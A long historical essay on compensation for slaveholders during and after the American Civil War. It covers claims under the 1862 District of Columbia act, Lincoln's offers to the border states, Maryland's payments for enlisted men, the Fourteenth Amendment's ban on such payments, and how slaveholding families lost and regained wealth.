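Smith Minor, an elderly farmer from Alexandria County, Virginia, had moved to Washington in 1861 with seven enslaved people after Confederate troops damaged his farm. That May he had voted for Virginia's secession. Voters announced their choice aloud, and Minor said neighbours had told him that opponents of secession would lose their property and be driven from the state. Three witnesses confirmed the threats, but all three had voted against secession, as had about two-thirds of the voters at his polling place. All seven enslaved people went free, but the commissioners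 refused Minor compensation "after some hesitation and reluctance", deciding that he could at least have stayed at home. They recommended his case to the charity of Congress, which does not seem to have helped him.

### Black claimants

Some of the claimants were Black men who had bought members of their own families. In 1850 Gabriel Coakley and two other men agreed to pay a Maryland owner $500 for a woman named Mary, whom Coakley married. Their six children were legally slaves because their mother was. The other two buyers transferred their interest in her to Coakley on 20 December 1861, four days after Wilson introduced his bill, though the timing may be a coincidence.

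In his petition, Coakley claimed $3,300 for his wife, the children and a woman named Ann Coakley, whom he had bought for one dollar. The form required him to describe them as any other owner would. He wrote that Mary did all his cooking, washing and ironing and was "moral industrious and temperate".

Mitchell reports that the commissioners turned down two Black men who had bought their own freedom and sought compensation for their wives and children. But they awarded Robert Gunnell $2,168.10 for ten people, the largest award to a freedman. Gunnell, who signed his petition with an X, had valued the ten at $4,900, and his award implies that the commissioners appraised them at $4,950. Three of the ten shared his surname, but he did not say whether they were relatives.

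A man who had bought his wife from a slaveholder had, in one sense, no loss to claim when the law freed her, but compensation would have refunded part of what he had paid for her freedom. If the commissioners did turn such men away, they refused some of the claimants with the best moral case for the money.

### The supplementary Act of July 1862

More than 100 owners never filed a claim. Some were openly disloyal, and others lived in Maryland or hoped to keep the people they held. The first Act had already freed the people these owners held, but the court clerk issued certificates of freedom from lists that owners had to file. On 12 July 1862 the U.S. Congress passed a supplementary Act that let people file for themselves if their owners had not, and receive certificates but no money. The Act also admitted Black witnesses in every court case in the District, not just in the commission's hearings.

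Another section declared free anyone whose owner let them work in the District at any time after 16 April, whatever the law of their home state. Under the first Act, an owner who brought someone in after that date could not claim payment, and now he also lost ownership of the person. When two Maryland owners asked the commissioners to cancel the free papers of people they had hired out in Washington, the commissioners sided with the freed people.

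The commissioners received 166 petitions from enslaved people and rejected 22. Most cases depended on whether the owner had consented to the petitioner living in the District, because someone who had fled there from Maryland was still legally a fugitive. Two Black witnesses testified that Elizabeth Johnson had lived in Washington for years, but nobody could show that her owner had agreed, and the commissioners denied her petition. Her niece, Maria Stevenson, belonged to the same owner and won her freedom with the help of Johnson's testimony.

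Alice Addison left Washington with her daughters and grandchildren three days before Lincoln signed the first Act because she feared the government would send freed people to Africa. They hid with her father, who was enslaved in Maryland, and came back five months later to claim their freedom. Their owners, the Soffells, had missed the deadline for compensation. According to Prologue Magazine, the Soffells explained that the Addisons were no longer living with them when the Act took effect.

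Philip Meredith, a waiter, belonged to the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. Meredith had lived in Washington for twenty-five years with Lee's knowledge, sending him most of his wages. A white clerk who had been Lee's legal agent confirmed the arrangement. The commissioners gave Meredith his certificate and paid Lee nothing.

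## Lincoln's offers to the border states and payments in Maryland

Congress could free people in Washington whether or not their owners agreed, but it had no such power in the border states of Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri. Abraham Lincoln therefore offered those states federal money to abolish slavery themselves. He made several offers between November 1861 and December 1862, and no state accepted.

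### The Delaware draft

Lincoln started with Delaware, which had only 1,798 enslaved people in 1860. In late November 1861 he drafted a bill for its legislature. Under the bill, according to a passage from *Big Enough to Be Inconsistent* quoted by the blog Delaware Liberal (2008), the federal government would pay $500 for each slave, and slavery would not end completely until 1893.

A newspaper text reproduced by Civil War Notebook (2011) contains a faster version of the Delaware plan. It would free enslaved people aged thirty-five or over within ninety days, younger people as they reached thirty-five, and anyone still enslaved on 1 January 1872. Children born to enslaved mothers after the act passed would serve until twenty-one if male and eighteen if female. The plan depended on Congress promising Delaware $900,000 in 6 per cent bonds to compensate owners, in ten annual instalments of $90,000.

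These terms were much better for slaveholders than the ones those in Washington got a few months later. A Delaware owner would have received about $500 per person on average, and could also have kept a twenty-five-year-old man working for almost ten more years. Owners in Washington received $300 per person on average and had to free everyone at once.

The plan failed by one vote in Delaware's house of representatives in February 1862, according to the blog Ricorant (2012). The legislature then declared that if the state's people wanted to abolish slavery, "they will do so in their own way", and that outside "suggestions of saving expense to the people" were improper.

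The passage in Delaware Liberal attributes the refusal to a fear that freed people would claim equal rights. The Delaware legislature's response when Congress freed the slaves in Washington supports this. It resolved that God had stamped the white races with superiority, and that the act was only the "key-note" of further wrongs to white people. Delaware had so few slaves that most white voters owned none and would have received nothing from the $900,000, so a higher price would have done little to reassure them.

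### Eighty-seven days of war

On 6 March 1862 Lincoln extended the offer to every slave state. He asked Congress to declare that the federal government should give money to any state that adopted "gradual abolishment of slavery". His message, which the teaching site DocsTeach reproduces, left each state a "perfectly free choice".

Lincoln's main argument was military. Confederate leaders hoped that if they won independence, the border states would eventually join them. He thought a border state would end that hope by beginning to abolish slavery, even if no state further south followed.

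In his *Letter to James A. McDougal*, written to a California senator, Lincoln compared the cost of compensated emancipation with the cost of the war. At $400 for each slave, compensating slaveholders in Delaware would cost $719,200, while the war cost $2 million a day. Adding Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia brought the number of slaves to 432,622 and the price to $173,048,800, less than the cost of eighty-seven days of war. He asked whether McDougall doubted that emancipation there would shorten the war by more than that.

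Paying the border states to end slavery would save money only if it led the Confederates to stop fighting. Otherwise, the Treasury would have to pay for both emancipation and the war. But Lincoln's schedule made the payments fairly easy to afford. A state might set 1 January 1882 as the date for slavery to end, and the United States would pay it in 6 per cent bonds over twenty years. Even after the last instalment, the interest would come to about $10.4 million a year, or just over five days of war spending.

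Congress approved the resolution on 10 April. It only stated a policy and set aside no money, an omission that the border states' representatives stressed. Bunk's *Troubled Indemnity*, an article on the history of compensation to slaveholders, incorrectly says that the resolution allocated $180 million.

### The border states' reply

Lincoln met some of the border-state representatives on 10 March. Two Marylanders, Cornelius Leary and John Crisfield, gave him little encouragement, according to *The Maryland Constitution of 1864*. On 12 July he called the border-state members to the White House and read them an appeal.

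In *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*, Lincoln warned that if the war went on, slavery in the border states would disappear "by mere friction and abrasion", leaving owners with nothing in return. He said it had already lost much of its value. He argued that it would be better for them "as seller, and the nation as buyer" to agree to a sale than to lose both the slaves and the purchase money in the fighting. He asked only that they decide at once to emancipate gradually. He also suggested that freed people could settle in South America, where land would be cheap.

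According to Ball (2013), in *Appeal to Border-State Representatives for Compensated Emancipation*, the members rejected the proposal by twenty to eight. The twenty sent a long reply on 14 July, reprinted as *Charles B. Calvert and John W. Menzies, Border State Congressmen*. They complained that Congress had rushed the March resolution through without time for them to consult their constituents. Many doubted that the Constitution allowed federal spending for such a purpose. They considered slavery a right of their states and did not see why loyal states should make a sacrifice that nobody asked of others.

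They also thought the price was ruinous. Buying all of the country's nearly four million slaves at $300 each would cost $1,200 million, and deporting them at $100 each would add $400 million. For the border states alone, they estimated about $478 million, nearly three times Lincoln's figure. Most of the difference came from including Virginia and Tennessee, which had seceded and held almost two-thirds of the enslaved people counted. At the same $300 each, the slaves of the four loyal states would have cost about $129 million before deportation.

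The twenty also rejected Lincoln's military reasoning. They argued that most white southerners were fighting because they believed the government meant to attack their property, and that emancipation would confirm that belief. They added that their own states would never join the Confederacy, so giving up slavery would prove nothing.

The border-state congressmen's strongest objection was that Lincoln had no money to offer. The Senate had overwhelmingly rejected a Kentucky senator's proposal to add $500,000 to the March resolution. "We cannot trust any thing to the contingencies of future legislation," the congressmen wrote. They said their states would give the proposal "careful consideration" if Congress put enough money at the president's disposal.

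Lincoln conceded this point at the meeting, according to the Wellsburg Herald's *President's Appeal to the Border States*. On 14 July he sent Congress a draft bill, printed in *Message from President Lincoln*, that would give 6 per cent bonds to any state that abolished slavery. He left the price per person blank. Wilson records that two days later a House committee reported its own bill, which covered the border states, Virginia and Tennessee. It offered $300 per person in thirty-year bonds, but Congress adjourned without passing it.

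Nobody tested whether the twenty signers of the reply would have accepted a funded offer, but there is reason to doubt it. Five of them, Charles Wickliffe, Garrett Davis, John Crittenden, Aaron Harding and John Menzies, had resisted emancipation in Washington that spring, even though Congress funded compensation there. They still hoped for a Union victory that left slavery intact, and while that seemed possible, an owner could reasonably prefer keeping his slaves to taking $300 for each.

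### The December amendments

Lincoln tried once more on 1 December 1862, a month before the Emancipation Proclamation declared slaves free in most Confederate territory. His *Annual Message to Congress (1862)* proposed a constitutional amendment promising payment, which would have answered the complaint about future legislation. Any state that abolished slavery before 1 January 1900 would receive federal bonds for each slave counted in the 1860 census, delivered in instalments if it abolished slavery gradually.

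People who had gained their freedom through the war would keep it, and the government would compensate their loyal owners. Congress could also pay to settle freed people abroad if they consented. Lincoln again left the price blank. He argued that a growing population would share the cost over thirty-seven years, whereas the war needed large sums immediately.

The amendments needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, which Lincoln acknowledged would have to include at least seven slave states. Owners could therefore block this plan as they had blocked the others. In January 1863 a House committee proposed a bill offering bonds for Missouri alone if it abolished slavery at once, but it never became law either.

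### The price of buying out every owner

Goldin estimated that buying the freedom of every slave in the United States in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion. She valued them at that year's market prices, using a sample of New Orleans bills of sale. An earlier estimate, based partly on a different sample from the same records, was about $1 billion higher.

Goldin assumed that the government would pay owners in thirty-year bonds at 6 per cent and raise about $195 million a year in taxes to pay them off. That came to about $7.25 a year for each white person, or 5 per cent of average income. She also considered refunding southerners' share of the tax, so that they would not help pay for their own compensation. She gives the resulting tax on everyone else as $9.66 a head, but her other figures imply about $9.06, so $9.66 is probably a mistake.

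Goldin assumed that freed people would still be available for hire, so buying out owners would not create a shortage of workers and drive up the price of the remaining slaves. In practice, many freed people worked fewer hours after the war. Economic historians whose work she later used estimated that freed people's agricultural labour fell by about a third, though she thought this was probably too high.

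The economic historian Roger Ransom reports that payments spread over twenty-five years would have tripled federal spending. Because the federal government was very small in 1860, this burden would have been similar to a tax of 5 per cent of income. A gradual scheme that kept children in bondage until eighteen or twenty-one would have cost taxpayers much less, because the children's labour would have covered part of the compensation.

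For comparison, *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (Goldin and Lewis, 1975) measures the war's cost in two ways. The direct cost is the sum of government spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. The second measure is the difference between what people would probably have consumed without a war and what they actually consumed, over the years to 1909. The table gives both in billions of 1860 dollars.

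| Measure | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of the war | 3.37 | 3.29 | 6.65 |
| Consumption lost because of the war | 5.23 | 9.48 | 14.70 |
| Purchase of all slaves at 1860 prices | | | 2.70 |

On these figures, the North alone could have paid for every slave in the country for less than it directly spent and lost in the war. Money paid to owners would also have stayed in the economy, whereas the war destroyed property and killed more than 600,000 people.

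The consumption figures are less certain than the direct costs because they depend on how fast the economy would have grown in peacetime. Under the assumptions least favourable to their argument, Goldin and Lewis's estimate for the North falls from $5.23 billion to $2.27 billion. The southern figure also includes up to $1.96 billion from freed people's choice to work less, which lowered the region's measured consumption but was a gain for people who previously had no say over their hours. Ransom removes that sum and the effect of weaker demand for cotton, and gives a total of about $10.4 billion, still almost four times the purchase price.

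### Why a cheaper settlement was not available

The comparison shows that a buyout could have left both sides better off than the war did. But neither side knew in 1861 what the war would cost, and Goldin's calculation deliberately leaves out bargaining. She notes that if all the costs had been known, the South could have "held out" for much more than the market value of its slaves.

Market value was also a poor guide to what owners would accept. A planter who sold a man in 1860 could use the money to buy another, but he could not do so if every owner sold at once and slavery ended. Slave prices had risen by about 5 per cent a year after inflation in the 1850s, so owners also had good reason to expect their property to be worth more if they waited.

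Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* objects more broadly that nobody put the choice to slaveholders and northern taxpayers, so there is no evidence of the prices they would have agreed on. The essay also argues that slaveholders wanted power over other people as well as income, and points to the long campaign of violence and segregation that white southerners kept up after the war despite the economic cost. Their conduct after a bitter defeat may not show what they would have accepted in 1860. Delaware is better evidence, because its legislators, while their own state was at peace, turned down an offer that would have cost the federal government less than half a day's war spending.

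In the British colonies and in Washington, owners bargained over the terms of abolition with a legislature that could impose it. They had a reason to settle because holding out might leave them with less. The border states could refuse Lincoln's offers and keep slavery for the time being. Lincoln could only warn them that the war would end slavery there anyway, as it soon did in Maryland.

### Enlistment and payment in Maryland

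By the summer of 1863, enslaved men in Maryland were leaving to join the Union army with or without their owners' approval. White men who owned no slaves had a selfish reason to welcome this, because each Black recruit counted towards their district's quota of soldiers. In October the War Department issued General Orders 329, which allowed the army to enlist enslaved men and promised owners loyal to the Union up to $300 for each man they freed.

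Amanda Kleintop's *Compensated Emancipation in Maryland during the Civil War* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2025) traces the results through War Department records. The orders covered most of the loyal slave states, though not Kentucky, where resistance to Black enlistment was fierce. A board of three Unionists judged the claims from Maryland and two neighbouring Virginia counties. An owner had to prove that the enslaved man had enlisted, file a deed freeing him or releasing him from service, and swear an oath of allegiance backed by two loyal witnesses.

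The offer succeeded where Lincoln's had failed largely because owners now expected to lose these men anyway. An army officer on Maryland's Eastern Shore reported that loyal owners were "glad of a last chance to receive some compensation for a property rendered worthless". Owners could also accept individually, without waiting for their state to abolish slavery.

Recruiting officers often failed to give owners the papers they needed, so the War Department repeatedly extended the original ten-day deadline. The board also struggled to decide who was loyal. Anonymous letters warned it that neighbours who had sworn the oath had voted for secession, or that disloyal owners were vouching for one another. Some Unionists offered to check a list of claimants from their county if they could remain anonymous.

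In February 1864 Maryland added its own payments of $100 to each enslaved man who enlisted and $100 to his owner. Congress wrote the federal promise into law the same month, so an owner could hope for up to $400 in all.

### The promise and the election of 1864

Maryland's voters were about to elect delegates to a convention that would decide whether to abolish slavery. On 31 March a Unionist named A. Randall told the board's president that the party's candidates in Anne Arundel County were "particularly anxious" to have some claims settled, because this "would operate to our great advantage".

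The War Department paid its first claims in April and early May. The board's clerk later explained that it had seemed necessary to pass some claims for each county, because even good Union men were saying the government did not mean to pay. One of the payments went to Levin Straughn, a member of the board.

Kleintop concludes that the promise of payment built support for Black enlistment and then for the new constitution that abolished slavery in Maryland later that year. Randall's letter shows that politicians expected payments to win votes, but it doesn't show how many votes they won. Enlistment itself was also weakening slavery, and some owners may have supported abolition because they had little left to protect. Still, the promise let loyal owners accept abolition without feeling that they had simply lost.

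Owners received very little of the federal money. The War Department probably paid only twenty-five claims, worth $6,900, to fourteen people. It then suspended payment, but the board kept hearing claims until November 1865, leaving $235,383 in awards unpaid. Each award was for no more than $300 per soldier, so the unpaid awards covered at least 785 soldiers. The department reported spending $39,685 on salaries and offices to hear owners' claims between 1864 and 1867, nearly six times what it is known to have paid the owners. The Fourteenth Amendment cancelled the remaining claims in 1868.

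Samuel Harrison, a Unionist slaveholder who had asked the board about the delay, later wrote that "faith was not kept by the Government with the loyal slave holders". In 1867 a committee chairman in the Maryland House of Delegates introduced resolutions that began by reciting Congress's offer of April 1862 and Lincoln's meetings with the border-state members. Maryland's representatives had rejected that offer while slavery in the state was still largely intact.

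Maryland kept its promise better. It paid $362,700 to 3,627 former owners. That is exactly $100 each, so 3,627 may be the number of enlisted men rather than of separate owners. By 1869 the state had also paid $317,450 to 3,409 formerly enslaved soldiers. Robert Riley, who enlisted in 1863, received his bounty in 1867, two years after the state compensated his former owner, Valentine Clements.

Slaveholders in Maryland received money for emancipation, although historians often describe Washington as the only place in the United States where this happened. Maryland's payments may have covered more people than the 2,989 for whom Congress paid in Washington, but they applied only to men who joined the army, a small fraction of the 87,188 people enslaved in Maryland in 1860. Owners received nothing for the women, children and older people whom the state's new constitution freed. Washington was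 the only place where the federal government paid owners as part of a general abolition.

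## The Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments: abolition without payment

In April 1862 Congress compensated slaveholders in Washington and offered money to any state that would abolish slavery. Six years later, the Fourteenth Amendment prohibited the federal government and every state from paying slaveholders for emancipation.

Congress abandoned compensation for slaveholders in stages. In June 1862 it freed slaves in the western territories without paying their owners. That summer's Confiscation Act and the Emancipation Proclamation freed people held by Confederates, also without payment. Congress approved the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865, and the states ratified it that December. The amendment included no provision for compensation, and it ended slavery in Kentucky and Delaware, which had never accepted Lincoln's offers of compensated emancipation.

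By 1865 the government no longer needed slaveholders to agree to emancipation, though it had earlier been willing to pay for their agreement. Republicans also increasingly believed that a truly loyal owner would give up his slaves willingly, according to Kleintop's article in the Journal of the Civil War Era. An owner who asked for money could therefore make his neighbours doubt his loyalty.

### The Fifth Amendment argument

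Opponents of uncompensated abolition relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of "just compensation" for takings. James Madison, who drafted the amendment, wrote in 1819 that slaves "could not be constitutionally taken away without just compensation". Stohler's *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism* treats the remark as circumstantial evidence that Madison was thinking of slavery when he drafted the clause. But he made the remark about thirty years after drafting the clause, so it is better evidence of how he read it by then.

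Stohler studied eighty-one state constitutions from 1776 to 1860 and found that proslavery delegates generally opposed compensation clauses where they expected to stay in power, because a promise to pay for property implied that the state could abolish slavery if it found the money. Delegates who feared losing control were more likely to support a clause, either to secure a fair price or to make abolition too expensive. At Lecompton in 1857, with antislavery settlers arriving in Kansas, proslavery delegates wrote a guarantee of payment into their proposed constitution. Maryland's constitution had gone further in 1837, allowing abolition only with full compensation and by unanimous votes of both houses before and after an election.

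During the Civil War, two northern politicians used the Fifth Amendment to argue against federal emancipation, as summarised in *Emancipation and Property Rights in Slaves* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). Senator Edgar Cowan of Pennsylvania held that laws freeing Confederate supporters' slaves violated the owners' right to due process, meaning proper legal proceedings before the government took their property. Representative Fernando Wood of New York objected to abolition by constitutional amendment as well as by ordinary law. He said that it either took property "without due compensation" or confiscated it "without the formality of trial and condemnation".

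If Wood's objection was correct, the government had to pay any owner who had done nothing wrong, and it could seize a traitor's property only after convicting him of treason. Trying several hundred thousand slaveholders one by one would have been impossible.

In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), a wharf owner sued the city because its street works had left the water at his wharf too shallow for large ships. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Fifth Amendment bound only the federal government, not the states. Maryland's slaveholders therefore had no Fifth Amendment claim when their state abolished slavery through its own constitution in 1864. Owners in Kentucky and Delaware had a better case, because their states kept slavery until the Thirteenth Amendment to the federal Constitution ended it.

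### Four replies and the loyal owner

Supporters of uncompensated abolition could answer Cowan and Wood in four ways. Each answer was hardest to defend when applied to a slaveholder in Kentucky or Delaware who had supported the Union throughout the war.

Abolitionists had long argued that people could never rightfully be property, so the government took nothing from an owner by freeing them. On that view, a loyal Kentucky slaveholder had no claim to compensation, because his title was no better than a Confederate's. But federal law had treated slaves as property for decades. The Constitution required the return of enslaved people who escaped to another state, and the Supreme Court had endorsed property in slaves in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857). Cramer (2019) points out in *Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation and the Failure to Comply with the Fifth Amendment* that Congress itself promised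 "a just compensation" in February 1864 to loyal owners whose slaves joined the army. Congress may have regarded this money as an inducement, but the phrase comes from the Fifth Amendment's rule on taking private property.

*United States v. Amy*, an 1859 case in Virginia, gave abolitionists some support for denying compensation. The court held that the government owed an owner nothing for the labour he lost when it jailed his slave for a crime, because the law was dealing with her as a person, even though she was also property. One could argue that emancipation also dealt with slaves as persons. But the court treated the loss to Amy's owner as incidental to her punishment, whereas the purpose of the Thirteenth Amendment was to end owners' title.

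The war powers offered another justification for freeing slaves without paying their owners. In 1861 General Benjamin Butler refused to return escaped slaves to a Confederate officer, calling them "contrabands of war", or enemy property that the army could keep. Congress then authorised the seizure of slaves used to support the rebellion, and Lincoln relied on his powers as commander-in-chief to issue the Emancipation Proclamation. None of these measures applied to a loyal owner in Kentucky, a state the Proclamation did not cover. The Thirteenth Amendment freed the people he held in December 1865, after the fighting had ended.

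The government could still owe loyal people payment for what it took out of military need during the war. In 1871 Congress set up the Southern Claims Commission to compensate southern Unionists for property the army had taken, but they could not seek payment for people the government had freed. According to Boujaoude (2017), the commission received about 22,298 claims and approved 32 per cent of them.

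Cramer concludes that the Proclamation would have been a taking if it had applied to the loyal states. He thinks it was not a taking in the Confederacy because, as he reads *Texas v. White* (1869), the rebel states had no constitutional protection during the war. This reading seems doubtful because the Court held in the same case that Texas had never left the Union. It would also deny protection to people in Texas who had opposed secession.

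Some Republicans argued that owners had forfeited their rights by joining the rebellion. This argument was persuasive against a Confederate general but did not apply to owners who had never been disloyal. It was also vulnerable to Wood's demand for a trial, and a presidential pardon could undo the forfeiture by restoring a former rebel's rights.

The remaining argument was that the Thirteenth Amendment had the same authority as the Fifth and came later, so it prevailed wherever the two conflicted. This argument applied to every owner, loyal or not, and did not require anyone to deny that slaves had been legal property. But the amendments may not have conflicted, because the government could have obeyed both by freeing all the slaves and paying their owners. A court reluctant to find that one constitutional provision had repealed another without saying so might have ruled that the slaves were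 free and that the Treasury owed their former owners money.

### The demand for payment and section 4

White southerners continued to seek payment for emancipated slaves after the Confederacy surrendered. In *Counting the Cost of Freedom*, Kleintop (2025) argues that their persistence led Congress to write a ban on such payments into the Fourteenth Amendment. Section 4 provides that "neither the United States nor any State shall assume or pay" Confederate debts or "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave", and declares all such debts and claims "illegal and void". The section also protects the Union's war debt.

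Congress had good reason to want the ban on compensation in the Constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment had freed people without settling whether slaveholders would be paid, and an ordinary law against payment could be repealed. Republicans feared that returning southern members would join northern Democrats to pass a compensation bill. The courts were also a danger, as Law & Liberty's *Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment and Compensation for Emancipation of Slaves* explains with a passage from the legal scholar Aynes. People remembered *Dred Scott*, even though the Chief Justice was now Salmon Chase, who had been a leading antislavery lawyer. A single slaveholder's successful lawsuit could have made the government liable to all the others.

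Congress estimated at the time that compensating all slaveholders would cost between $1.6 billion and $2 billion, or roughly $400 to $500 for each of the nearly four million people enslaved in 1860. This was well below pre-war prices. Cramer cites a market value of $3.1 billion for enslaved people in 1860, or 49 per cent of all property in the South. On these 1860 figures, the congressional estimate was between a quarter and a third of the value of southern property, although Law & Liberty describes it as about half.

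Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment barred compensation for freed slaves and made no exception for loyal owners, including those in Kentucky. It also cancelled the payments Congress had promised in 1864 to owners of enlisted men, which Congress had already suspended by law in 1867. Some Republicans defended the ban by telling their opponents that the government would pay for their slaves if they first "call the dead to life". This was a strong answer to people who had started the war, but it was less fair to a Unionist slaveholder whose son had died fighting for the North.

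The ban on state payments also prevented any southern legislature controlled by former slaveholders from taxing everyone in the state, including freed people, to compensate owners. Haiti's government had taxed Haitians in much the same way to compensate the French colonists.

According to Law & Liberty, the clause received little debate because the states had to accept or reject the amendment as a whole. The limited debate is compatible with Kleintop's account of a long campaign, because few people in Congress were likely to speak for former slaveholders while most southern states had no members there.

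Compensation remained a political issue after the claims had ended. Noyalas (2025), in *Book Review*, reports Kleintop's finding that Republicans warned voters for decades that Democrats would undo the amendment and pay former owners. The warnings are weak evidence of what Democrats intended, because Republicans gained votes by making them. Some politicians did propose payment, including John H. Williamson, who had been enslaved in Georgia and ran for Congress in 1892 on a proposal to compensate both former slaves and former owners as a way of reconciling them.

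Many former Confederates later played down their demand for payment because it did not fit the Lost Cause, the version of history in which the South had fought for states' rights and not for slavery. Kleintop argues that they succeeded so well that most accounts of the period omit the campaign. She also argues that the fight over owners' claims undermined freed people's efforts to obtain reparations, although section 4 does not prohibit paying people for having been enslaved.

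### Debts for people who were now free

Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment prohibited governments from compensating slaveholders but did not expressly cancel private debts. Many people had bought slaves on credit before the Civil War, and after 1865 the sellers sued for payment. *The Contract Controversy* (Perrone, 2023) describes this dispute as one of the central legal battles of Reconstruction. Judges disagreed about whether the Thirteenth Amendment had ended only slavery or also the debts that came from it.

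*Osborn v. Nicholson*, a leading U.S. Supreme Court case, arose from a slave sale in Arkansas. In March 1861 Osborn sold a man named Albert, aged about twenty-three, to Nicholson for a promissory note of $1,300 at 10 per cent interest, due on 26 December. Osborn guaranteed that Albert was sound in body and mind and "a slave for life". The federal government freed Albert on 1 January 1862, six days after the note was due, and Nicholson had still not paid.

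When Osborn sued in 1869, Nicholson argued that he owed nothing because Albert had not remained a slave for life. Arkansas's 1868 constitution had also cancelled all contracts for the sale of slaves. Federal judge Henry Caldwell sided with Nicholson, finding that enforcing the contract would be inconsistent with both the Arkansas constitution and the Thirteenth Amendment (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Osborn v. Nicholson*).

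The Supreme Court reversed his decision in its December 1871 term. Justice Noah Swayne first held that the Arkansas constitution could not bar enforcement of the contract, because the federal Constitution forbids states to impair existing contracts. He then held that Osborn's guarantee had been true when he made it. The guarantee did not cover later government action, just as someone who sold land did not promise that the state would never run a railway through it. Nicholson could have asked for a clause protecting him against emancipation.

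Swayne found a close precedent in British Guiana. A planter there had sold the services of 153 apprentices for £7,800, to be paid in six yearly instalments. The colony ended apprenticeship after the buyer had paid four instalments. An English court made the buyer pay the remaining £2,600, and so bear the loss from early emancipation, because the apprentices' services had belonged to him when the law changed.

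Swayne also ruled that Osborn's right to the money had "vested", or become legally complete, before the Thirteenth Amendment. He reasoned that courts should not assume a new law destroys such rights unless its wording clearly requires it, and the amendment did not mention contracts. Whatever the judges thought of slavery, he wrote of Nicholson's obligation, "we have no choice but to give it effect". By then, simple interest had more than doubled the debt.

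Chase, the only justice to dissent, argued that contracts for slaves violated natural justice and could survive only while positive law supported them, the principle Mansfield had stated in *Somerset*. In his view, the contracts lost their force once the Thirteenth Amendment removed that law. He added that the ban on compensation in section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment could be "vindicated only on these principles". He thought the Constitution could not consistently deny owners any payment for emancipation while the courts made buyers pay for people who were no longer slaves.

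A defender of the majority could reply that Osborn wanted Nicholson to keep a promise, whereas a slaveholder seeking compensation wanted public money. But Swayne's reasoning suggests that Congress had been wise to adopt section 4. He compared emancipation to eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use, and said that both ended the owner's title in the same way. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it uses that power. Swayne also refused to read an unstated loss of rights into the Thirteenth Amendment. Without section 4, a former slaveholder could have used both points in a suit against the Treasury.

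Sellers who won in court were not always paid. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, cite research on more than 8,000 pre-war mortgages in Louisiana, South Carolina and Virginia, where mortgages that included slaves as security had raised 63 per cent of the money. Emancipation destroyed the security, and many debtors had little else with which to pay. One historian they quote wrote that people who had bought slaves on credit were no longer liable to the sellers. This was legally wrong after *Osborn*, but it may describe fairly well what sellers could collect.

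### How slaveholding families lost and regained wealth

Between 1860 and 1870 the median wealth of white southern households fell by 38 per cent, and wealth at the ninetieth percentile fell by 75 per cent. These declines reflect the war and the collapse of land prices as well as emancipation. To isolate the effect of emancipation, *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares families that were equally rich before the war but owned different numbers of enslaved people.

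Suppose two households in the same state were each worth $20,000 in 1860. One had most of its wealth in slaves, while the other owned one slave and a good deal of land. Both lived through the same war, so a larger fall in the first household's wealth by 1870 would probably reflect emancipation.

The economists started with the 1860 census, which recorded wealth, and a separate schedule that listed slaveholders and the people they held. They matched about 175,000 of the schedule's 422,000 slaveholders to the census by name and county. They then looked for the same men in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940. The main comparisons cover about 22,000 fathers, 41,000 sons and 14,000 grandsons.

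The table shows how families that had owned more than one slave fared relative to equally wealthy families that had owned one. The percentages are calculated from the estimates that Ager and colleagues published with their article.

| People held in 1860 | Fathers' wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
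| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |
| 18 or more | −39% | −12% | −5% |

In the American Economic Association interview *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan put the biggest slaveholders' losses higher, at about 50 to 70 per cent. The gap may be partly due to a different comparison group. She said that families with only one or two slaves lost about 20 per cent more than similarly wealthy families. If an owner of one slave ended up 20 per cent behind a family with none, and the largest owners ended up 39 per cent behind him, the largest owners would have been about 51 per cent behind the family with none.

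According to the study, slaveholders' sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. The figures support this for most slaveholding families, but the evidence is less certain for the largest owners, whose grandsons' incomes could plausibly have been anywhere from 16 per cent below to 7 per cent above those of the comparison group.

The 1900 census also did not record wealth, so the researchers estimated each son's wealth from what men with the same occupation in the same place had typically owned in 1870. Two farmers in one county therefore count as equally rich even if one had ten times as much land. This could hide some of the remaining gap, or some of the former slaveholders' success.

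The recovery was also only relative to other white southerners. Even southern families without typical slaveholding surnames held 44 to 68 per cent less wealth in 1870 than northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. Their sons were still at least 30 per cent behind in 1900. The 2019 draft attributes most of this gap to the South's weak agriculture and slow industrial growth.

Ager and colleagues think family connections are the most likely explanation for the recovery. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own. These in-laws could help a young man enter a new business when banks had little to lend. Edward Copelan of Greene County, Georgia, came from a planter family that had lost its slaves and much of its wealth. He left farming to work as a clerk and became a successful merchant. The researchers found little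 evidence that inherited business ability explained the recovery, but they could not observe the loans and favours that passed between families.

The amendments ended slaveholders' property in people, but former slaveholders kept most of their land, their family ties and some of their political power. They lobbied for vagrancy laws and for rules against luring workers away, which made it harder for freed people to change employers. *Long Shadow of Slavery* traced the family backgrounds of Texas legislators from 1860 to 1900 and found that slaveholding families continued to hold office long after abolition.

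Compensation might still have made a difference to individual families. Britain paid owners at the Cape at very different rates, and the 2019 draft cites a study finding that slaveholders' sons there lived shorter lives if their families had received a smaller share of their slaves' value.

### Land promised to freed people

Freed people had asked for land before the war ended. In January 1865, twenty Black ministers and lay leaders met General William Sherman and Secretary of War Edwin Stanton in Savannah, Georgia. Their spokesman, Garrison Frazier, had bought his own freedom in 1857. *African and Native American foodways and resilience* quotes his request for land that freed people could farm "until we are able to buy it".

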